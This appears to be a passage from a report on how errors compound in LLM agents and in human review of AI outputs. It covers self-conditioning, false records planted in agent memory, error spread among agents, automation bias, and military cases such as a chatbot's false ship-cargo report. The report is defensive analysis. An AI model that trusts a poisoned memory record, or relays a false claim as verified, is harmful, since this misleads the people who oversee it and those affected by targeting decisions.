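Sinha and colleagues tested whether an LLM's error rate stays constant over a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failed runs.

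The models might have coped badly with longer contexts, or their own mistakes might have caused new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was false. With an error-free history, accuracy on turn 100 was below its starting level, which shows an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history of mistakes with another mistake.

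This is a loop in the sense used in this report. Suppose the error rate on the next turn is 1% plus half the share of past answers that were wrong. That share drifts towards 2%, twice the error rate without feedback. With nine tenths instead of half, it drifts towards 10%. These fractions, invented for illustration, act as the loop gain.

Larger models handled long histories better but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the history contained more mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software deleted each turn's reasoning before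 the next turn. Prompting models without this training to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

The researchers also tried three cheaper remedies:

- **Shorter context.** Showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy considerably, because fewer old mistakes were visible. This works when the latest total contains everything the next step needs, which is often untrue of real tasks.
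- **Self-checking.** Telling the model to verify its previous total helped some models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
- **Voting.** Taking the majority of several answers on each turn brought only a marginal gain.

Adding up numbers is far simpler than most work people give to agents, so Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because they depend on one team's reading of other people's notes.

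A single false value can persist even when it causes no new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model process a ledger of 400 records and write a running count on every line. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 lines. In a later experiment, Serval added 10 to the count on one of the model's earlier lines. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never corrected it. The error neither grew nor shrank, so the gain in the loop model was 1.

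Irrelevant text before each record also made the count wrong in all 20 runs. An accurate list of the codes already processed had the same effect, although it helped the model recognise duplicates. Text that improves one part of an agent's work can therefore disrupt another, so developers need to measure each part separately.

### Stored memory as a loop

Agents that work on many tasks usually keep a memory outside the model. After a task, the agent writes a record of what it did. When a similar task arrives, software retrieves the most relevant records and adds them to the context. The agent then acts and records what it did again. A false record can therefore influence a later action, and the record of that action then supports the false one.

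In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when agents store everything. They tested three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path and one classified attacks on networked devices. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding to memory.

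| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what another LLM approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding every record was worse than adding none for all three agents, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. This happens because an agent that retrieves a record of a very similar task produces a very similar output, a tendency Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. It helps when the record is right but spreads the error when the record is wrong. To test this, they replaced the outputs in the driving agent's retrieved records with the correct paths. The agent did better at once, and its advantage over the ordinary version grew during the run both when every record was added and when only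 those approved by an LLM were.

For the last row, the researchers simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each output with the known answer, so the result shows the value of having correct answers rather than the value of review itself. The LLM filter is closer to what a unit in the field could use, and on the driving task it did worse than adding no outputs.

Some agents keep a single summary and rewrite it after every step, which can let a false claim survive even when new observations contradict it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a text-based science simulation whose summary placed it in the bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance. The next observation reported that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The rewritten summary corrected the room but kept the false contents through several more observations of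 an empty pot. Later the summary again placed the agent in the bathroom. The claim about the pot eventually became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. The researchers selected this episode afterwards, so it shows that false claims can persist this way but not how often they do.

### Lessons that turn chance into rules

Many agents store lessons as well as events. A lesson is shorter than a full record and easier to apply, but it goes beyond what the agent observed. If one drone flight over road A fails in fog, the agent might store the lesson "avoid road A".

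In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a chance failure can mislead an agent in this way. Each of the 256 invented situations offered two tools for the same job. A log of 180 to 365 past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key condition, the better tool had just failed by chance, and an LLM wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. The better tool was still the right choice, because one more failure hardly changes its success rate. For example, the rate for a tool that had worked in 216 of 240 runs would fall only from 90.0% to 89.6%.

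Across 11 models, readers chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from the chance failure and in 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note. Both groups had the same log and information about the failure, so the lesson added no new evidence. Its effect resembles double counting in tracking systems. Nakayashiki points out that the design cannot separate the effect of the lesson's advice from that of being told about the failure twice.

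The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was 4.2 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points when it did not. Without that statement, a reader could reasonably suspect that the better tool had just broken, so choosing the worse tool was not always a clear mistake. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. The study tested one lesson and one choice per case, and nobody carried out the chosen action, so it measured only one step of the loop.

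Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent could relearn a false rule from its own records. The rule shapes what the agent does, the agent records those actions, and a later summary of the records produces the same rule again. They call this error reproduction. Deleting the rule does not stop it, because the records the rule influenced remain. Suppose an agent holds the rule that covered trucks carry rockets, and therefore searches only covered trucks. If the rule were deleted, every rocket in the agent's records would still have come from a covered truck, and a new summary would probably restore the rule.

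The researchers compared agents on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science exercises, using three models and ten rounds of memory updates. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, agents that stored raw records completed 53.5% of new tasks, those that stored derived rules completed 49.0%, and those that stored both completed 49.3%. Agents without a memory averaged about 41%, so the paper's title overstates the general case, though it fits some combinations. On the science exercises, for example, Llama 4 Scout completed 9.4% of tasks without a memory and 7.2% with both kinds of record. The evidence that agents reproduce errors is weaker than the evidence on task completion, because the researchers found associations between earlier and later rules, which do not establish that one caused the other.

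### How a false record comes to look like evidence

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed individual errors through the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. They took questions the assistant had answered correctly, changed one fact in the relevant records, let the conversation and its memory updates run to the end, and asked again. Rerunning a conversation can alter an answer by chance, so they compared each false edit with a harmless one that only reordered sentences.

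After a plausible false value entered memory, 45% of answers were wrong, compared with 2% after the harmless edits. When the records omitted the fact, 28% were wrong, compared with 3%. Most of the false values were still in memory at the end of the conversation. Of the wrong answers that followed from them, 97% quoted the false record as evidence, so a person checking whether those answers had a source would have found one.

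The damage depended heavily on what else the memory contained. A false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or stored image supported the right answer, and by 10 points when one did. The flour truck example is the more dangerous case, because the classifier sent its label to the database without the picture.

Jiang and colleagues introduced one error at a time. They expect errors repeated across several records to be harder to find, because each false record appears to confirm the others.

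### Several agents sharing messages

In a team of agents, one agent's conclusion becomes another agent's input. Suppose each false message reaches four agents who have not seen it, and each of them has a 30% chance of repeating it. Each false message then leads to 1.2 more on average, so the error tends to keep spreading while enough agents have not yet seen it. If a coordinator stops more than one in six of these messages, the average falls below 1 and the error dies out. An agent that receives the same claim several times may also count each repetition as separate evidence.

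Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four team structures in 180 combinations of model, task and team. They calculated an error amplification factor by dividing a team's error rate by a single agent's. The factor was 17.2 for teams whose members worked in parallel without checking one another, and 4.4 for teams in which a coordinator collected and reviewed the work.

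These factors presumably reflect errors made along the way, many of which did not decide the outcome. They cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because a ratio of 17.2 would require the single agent to fail on fewer than 6% of tasks, and single agents failed far more often than that. Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts. On tasks whose steps had to be done in order, every team structure did 39% to 70% worse.

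In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly by making one member of a team faulty and recording how far the team's performance fell. It fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others who also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two structures without a coordinator. Both studies support using a coordinator, but a coordinator that accepts a false report passes it to everyone, and neither study shows how a team would perform if the coordinator were the faulty agent.

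### Keeping observations and discarding conclusions

The memory experiments used simulated homes and shops, hospital records, driving data and conversations about photographs, and the researchers knew the correct answers. None was a battlefield test. A real incident, such as the chatbot report on a Chinese ship discussed later with the other military cases, is closer to actual use but offers no controlled comparison.

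The simplest remedy is to store what the agent observed separately from what it concluded. The record for the flour truck would hold the image, time and sensor in one field and "classified as hostile, 95% confidence" in another, linked field. A later program could then re-examine the image instead of trusting the label. The difference between 68 and 10 points in the MemDoctor experiment suggests how much this could help, although the experiment did not test separate storage itself. Keeping the image does not help if the image is misleading, for example because the truck is a decoy.

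Wang and colleagues went further and discarded the conclusions. Their agent keeps records of its actions and their outcomes, works out new advice from those records when a task needs it, and deletes the advice afterwards. It completed 59.9% of new tasks on average, 6.4 percentage points more than agents that used raw records alone. To isolate the effect of deletion, they tested a version that wrote the same kind of advice but kept it for later tasks.

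| Model and task | Advice deleted | Advice kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Deletion helped in all four cases, and much more with the weaker model. It is unclear from the scores whether old advice did harm because it was false or only because it was irrelevant and took up space. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the stored records are still partly influenced by past advice.

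An agent that must keep its lessons can write them more carefully. Nakayashiki added three sentences to the instructions, telling the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand. This reduced the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, and also telling the model to say so if nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, which still chose the worse tool more than 15% of the time.

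### Deleting bad records

Memory can also improve if software removes records that have led to poor results. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record once an agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it had a low average score. When they scored those tasks against the correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. When they also deleted rarely used records, the hospital agent had 248 records and 42.9% accuracy, compared with 2,411 records and 13.0% accuracy when it stored everything.

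The same rule did harm when an LLM did the scoring without the correct answers. Accuracy fell from 37.0% to 34.0% for driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% for network attacks, which was below that of the agent that never changed its memory. An unreliable judge keeps false records that seem plausible and removes true ones that seem implausible. On a battlefield, a system that treats every destroyed vehicle as a successful strike would keep the records that led it to strike the flour truck.

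Choi and colleagues point out that quick deletion leaves fewer true claims in memory as well as fewer false ones, so a test should count both. They compared several ways of training a model to write better summaries, and the best raised the average score on unfamiliar science exercises from 45.2 to 49.0, but they did not measure whether the summaries contained fewer false claims.

### Verification from outside the memory

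A correct value from an independent source can remove an error quickly. When Serval gave the model the true count before each new record, all 20 runs with a corrupted counter returned to the right number within two records. Under a stream of irrelevant text, the same reminder prevented every counting error, while 15 of 20 runs without it went wrong. The experiment shows the effect of a perfect source, since the reminder came from software that knew the true count, but it doesn't show how to find such a source.

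Checks against the agent's own memory are much less effective. Jiang and colleagues built a system that traces a doubtful answer back through retrieval, updating and writing, and repairs the stage where it finds a fault. Without outside feedback, the system detected no fault in two thirds of the cases with a planted false value, because the stored records supported the answer. On one full set of 1,711 questions, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. With feedback on whether each answer was right, it recovered the correct answer in 62% of the cases with planted errors. Even then, it tended to attribute false values to the answering stage, because the record they came from appeared sound.

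An outside check can be useful even if it is occasional and misses some errors. Suppose that in the earlier chain of 100 steps at 99% accuracy, a check after every ten steps catches 90% of faulty blocks, which the agent then repeats. The chance of finishing without an error rises from 37% to 90%, with about nine extra steps. This assumes that the check never rejects good work and that the agent can undo its actions, so the check should come before any irreversible step, such as a strike. If the check relies on the same false record as the agent, it catches nothing and the chance stays at 37%.

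### Voting on every step

When no outside source is available, developers can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They assigned each move to a new agent, which received the current position and the strategy but not the history. The system kept asking for answers until one led the runner-up by three votes, and it discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format because these often indicate confused reasoning.

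If there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability p, the chance that the right one is first to lead by k votes is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ)

With p = 99% and k = 3, the group makes about one wrong decision in a million, which gives only a 34% chance of a perfect game. Raising the required lead to four votes makes that chance about 99%. Modest models can therefore complete very long tasks, as long as the votes are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

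| One vote is right | Right answer leads by 3 first | Right answer leads by 5 first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 40% | 23% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

The lower half of the table shows why voting fails when the voters share an error. If most copies of a model mistake a covered flour truck for a rocket carrier, each extra vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Choi and colleagues cite research in which language models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer in separate attempts, and this was hard to detect with existing methods. Copies of one model that read the same false record are similarly prone to shared errors, which may be one reason voting helped so little in the tests by Sinha and colleagues.

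Adding more votes also cannot correct errors that all the voters share. If all the voters make the same mistake on one step in 10,000, a task of a million steps will contain about 100 such errors, whether the required lead is three votes or 300. The puzzle produced almost no shared errors because its rules are fixed, the position is fully visible and the researchers supplied a correct strategy. For the truck, using different models would help only if they made different mistakes, and they might all misread the same photograph. A second photograph from another angle, or a report from someone who had looked under the tarpaulin, could reveal a shared error.

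## When human reviewers correct errors and when they reinforce them

In most military systems, a person is supposed to supply the outside evidence that voting among copies of one model cannot. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the 2026 US campaign against Iran, said that AI tools did the initial screening of data so that human analysts could focus on deeper analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

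A reviewer who looks at the drone's picture of the flour truck and recognises sacks under the tarpaulin adds independent evidence, while one who only reads "hostile, 95%" and clicks "approve" repeats the classifier's claim under a human name. The database may record both as human approval.

Suppose the classifier flags 100 trucks as hostile and 60 of them are. A reviewer who properly examines a case judges it correctly 80% of the time, whether the truck is hostile or harmless. The table shows what happens as the reviewer approves more labels without looking.

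| Labels approved unexamined | Hostile trucks approved | Harmless trucks approved | Approvals that are right | False labels removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48 | 8 | 86% | 80% |
| Half | 54 | 24 | 69% | 40% |
| Nine tenths | 59 | 37 | 62% | 8% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0% |

The last column is the fraction c from the loop model. With a gain of 1.2, c must exceed one sixth to stabilise the loop. This reviewer could accept half of the labels without checking them and still meet that condition, but could not do so with nine tenths.

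### How a reviewer becomes a relay

The shift from correcting errors to reinforcing them usually starts with the order in which the reviewer sees things. An officer who reads the label "hostile" before looking at the picture checks whether the picture fits the label, and a tarpaulin on a truck fits well enough. Software that recommends actions further limits what the officer considers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes tools that gather and display battlefield data from tools that suggest courses of action, and argues that the second kind reshapes the decision itself. If the screen offers three ways to strike the truck, the officer may compare them without ever asking whether to strike.

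Shortage of time makes this worse. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working for the full 24 hours. A large headquarters can manage that, but armies buy the software partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier case in which a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes if they did nothing else. The strike totals don't show how much review took place, since planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war.

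Even an officer who has time to review the truck's file may find only evidence from the same system. The file might contain a risk score, a list of repeat sightings and a written summary, all derived by software from the first label. Reading it more carefully doesn't help, because the source it cites may be the false record itself, as in the MemDoctor experiment.

Finally, the database stores the approval as a new fact. A later program finds the classifier's label and the officer's confirmation and treats them as two sources. If engineers then retrain the classifier on human-approved labels, the original mistake enters the training data as a verified example.

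### Bias that passes from people to machines and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) reports experiments with a total of 1,401 participants on whether people absorb a machine's bias. In the main task, people saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. The first participants chose sad about 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time.

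The network exaggerated the lean because it was rewarded for matching the labels. If 53 of 100 people call an ambiguous group sad, a network matches the most labels by answering "sad" every time. At this step, the excess over an even split grew about fivefold, from 3 percentage points to 15. By a rough calculation, the whole loop would sustain itself if people took on a fifth of the network's bias.

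New participants then judged faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over time, even the answers they gave before seeing the network's became more biased towards sad. The shift was significantly smaller among people who saw other people's answers instead of the network's. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference to both the network's stronger bias and how people regard AI. They also found that participants often underestimated the AI's influence on them. But in a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's judgments more accurate.

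Judging faces in a laboratory is very different from identifying trucks, and participants had no other source to consult. The result still matters for long deployments, because a reviewer who works with one system for months may learn its bias and apply it to cases they believe they are judging on their own.

### Wrong advice in an aircraft-recognition task

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong output, such as the truck's label (an error of commission), or to overlook something because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured errors of commission in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. An adviser, described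 as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and respondents could keep or change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Few people were at the top of that scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

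In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier trials, where the picture contained everything needed for a correct answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those where the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, adjusted for differences between the groups, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

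The gap is large and remained after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, but it is less clear that training explains it. The cadets had a much stronger background in AI, but neither that nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The two groups also differed in ways the adjustment did not cover. The cadets were at one American institution in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

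The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it would be sensible. In the experiment, though, the description was uninformative, because the advice was right or wrong at random, and advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often. An overconfident system, such as the Air Force target recogniser, could mislead people with the same habit.

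### What survey experiments can show about combat

The strength of these experiments is that participants were randomly assigned an adviser, so differences between the conditions reflect the adviser. The comparison between cadets and the public lacks this protection because people were not randomly assigned to West Point.

Neither experiment can supply an error rate for combat. The cadets were students without an officer's years of habit. They spent about 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and no one could die if they were wrong. Fear and fatigue could make an officer rely more on the machine, while responsibility for a death could make the same officer more careful, so the error rate in combat could be higher or lower than in the experiments.

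The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate in a system it kept using, so the results are probably too favourable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) draws on an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people's attention fades when they have little to do but monitor. A reviewer who sees 50 labels a day from a classifier that is right 99% of the time meets a false one only about once every two days.

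The design also left out errors of omission. No respondent's answer went into a database that shaped the next picture, so the study measured how people respond to one false output but not whether their approval made the error grow. An army's own rules could matter more than any of this. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedure requires officers to accept the system's output, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from the individual's bias.

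### Confirmation by search

A reviewer can also start the loop by asking a system to support a suspicion. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, joined US Central Command (CENTCOM) in 2023 as its first adviser on AI, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). In an interview published in November 2026, he reportedly described someone who suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks that a black pickup parked nearby has a military connection. This person asks an AI system for supporting evidence instead of testing the idea. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 apparent matches, but the house may still be the wrong target.

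This account comes from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet that credits the Fars news agency, so it is a retelling by one side in the war. The figure of 15,000 comes from a hypothetical example, not a documented query. The reasoning holds regardless of who reports it. The system needn't invent anything, since it does exactly what the user asked.

According to the article, many of the matches could also come from one original source, which would make them a single piece of evidence repeated. But a one-sided search misleads even when every match is independent. Suppose there are 30 independent clues about a harmless house, and each has a two-in-three chance of being right. About 20 will suggest that the house is harmless and 10 that it is hostile. Each clue halves or doubles the odds that the house is hostile. If 1 house in 100 is hostile, all 30 clues reduce the probability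 that this one is to about 1 in 100,000. A search for evidence of hostility returns only the 10 hostile clues, and anyone who treats them as the whole record will put the probability at 91%.

Large databases also pose a problem because a search for something common will return many matches anywhere. An analyst can estimate how many matches an innocent house would produce by running the same query on 20 similar houses that nobody suspects. If most of them also return around 15,000 matches, the analyst has learned nothing about the first house from its result.

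### Which review procedures help

Having reviewers judge a picture before they see the system's label has the clearest rationale, because it keeps the label from influencing their first look and leaves a record of their independent judgment. It isn't enough by itself. In both the aircraft and the face experiments, people answered first, but some then changed their answer to match the machine's. Neither experiment compared this order with showing the machine's answer first, so they don't measure how much the procedure helps. A unit that adopts it should store the first answer separately, so that a later change doesn't overwrite the only independent evidence.

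**Asking for contrary evidence** directly addresses the one-sided search. The request should be specific. For example, a reviewer could ask what the drone would have seen if the house belonged to a family, and whether any sensor was in a position to see it. A general request for counterarguments is weaker because a language model can produce a plausible case for either side. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with outputs and verify them independently. They also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. This evidence supports the general approach, but it doesn't come from a test of contrary searches in targeting.

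**Training** has strong advocates, and evidence from West Point suggests it may help. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency, calls trained people the best detectors of bad data. But they can detect it only if they have something to compare it with, and the 2024 study suggests that a short course in AI could make some people more trusting without improving their judgment. Practice on actual failures seems more promising. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and an army could mix known false labels into the review queue. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the unit can estimate c with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The software must remove the planted labels afterwards, or the test will contaminate the database.

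Simple arithmetic supports **workload limits**, though none of these experiments varied the number of cases per person. If 60 labels arrive each hour and ten reviewers can properly examine four each, the queue grows by 20 an hour. Without a limit, the reviewers will probably speed up until they are passing labels on without checking them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026. According to Young Journalists Club, one witness argued that an approval button does not prove effective human control. A limit works only if the surplus labels stay marked as unreviewed and no later program counts them as confirmed. Limits cause delay, so reviewers should start with decisions that nobody can reverse.

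### Rejecting correct outputs

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting a correct output, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the first table, the reviewer who examined every case removed 32 of the 40 false labels but also rejected 12 of the 60 hostile trucks. If the database then lists those 12 as harmless on the reviewer's authority, later programs will make plans that assume they are. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

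The counts in their experiment suggest that it overstates how common this failure is. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, many times the rates for following wrong advice. Given the share of trials that included AI advice, 236 cadets doing five easy trials each should have received advice in about 520 trials. The paper's total is 516, so trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet can't have been excluded. Since about half of the advice was correct, the 229 reported rejections would be nearly nine in ten of all the correct advice the cadets received. Most of these were probably cases where the cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

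The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often people distrust a machine that is right. A fair measure would count only cases where the reviewer initially disagreed with the system, and would report separately how often the reviewer then accepted a wrong answer and how often they rejected a correct one. Units that plant false labels in the queue can also measure the second rate by including vehicles they have already confirmed as hostile. A reviewer who rejects every label would catch all the planted errors but would also wrongly reject these vehicles.

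## Four military cases traced from false data to action

In real operations, nobody plants known false labels in the queue, so a military error usually becomes public only after something has gone wrong. Enough is public about four cases to trace the false information from its origin to the resulting action. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. In February 2026, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet, and in 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet.

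The Gettysburg and Patriot cases concern older automation, which applies rules engineers wrote in advance and does not learn from its own outputs. They are still useful because the false information passed between machines and people much as it would with newer software. The main question in each case is whether the error gained credibility as it passed from one step to the next.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

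CNN broke this story on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relay the sequence that CNN's sources described:

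1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into an AI chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.
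5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

The third step added no evidence, but it probably made the claim more believable. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. Officers who receive such a report normally assume an analyst has weighed the sources.

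The effect can be large when the claim is unlikely. Suppose 1 ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot always recognises them but also wrongly reports them on 1 harmless ship in 100. Among 10,000 ships it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so its answer alone justifies a probability of about 1%. An officer who reads the same claim in a formal report, and has found such reports right 19 times out of 20, might put it at 95%. These numbers are invented, but the gap arises in the same way as the false certainty of the two ground stations that exchanged a single sighting.

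The error therefore gained credibility as it spread, because somebody reused an AI output. This is error consolidation in a single pass. No account describes a second pass, in which the chatbot used the finished report as evidence or another agency counted it as confirmation.

The evidence against the claim was in the intelligence the analyst had started from. Officials found the mistake by going back to that intelligence, and reading the report more carefully would probably not have revealed it. But they checked very late, and nobody has publicly explained what prompted them. It could have been a routine procedure or one person's doubts, and anyone who wants to rely on the same check again needs to know which.

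If the boarding had gone ahead, the boarding party would have seen the cargo. This would have risked a clash with China, but it would have produced ground truth, which a missile strike destroys.

Much of the account is unconfirmed. It rests on four people whom CNN did not name. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, whose intelligence the analyst used, responded to CNN. One of the four called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The passages of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attribute the preparations to board to only two of the four. One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air.

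It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew of the chatbot's mistake. One source told CNN that the episode was not isolated, but the public accounts give no details of other cases.

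### The school in Minab, February 2026

US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike relied on outdated US records that classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, although it had become a school by 2019.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the old classification stayed in place. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

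The Decoder reports that The New York Times found the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about the year of the analyst's note, and it could have been taken before or after the changes became visible.

Repeated reviews that all use the same material offer little protection, as do votes among copies of one model. A review can even do harm if the database records its date, because an old classification then looks recently confirmed. The published reports do not establish that this happened at Minab.

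The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The problem therefore went beyond one missed note, and commanders could have received other outdated entries in the same way.

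Target vetting, an optional further check in US doctrine, might have caught the error. It tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting would be unthinkable on the first day of a new campaign.

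#### How many people died

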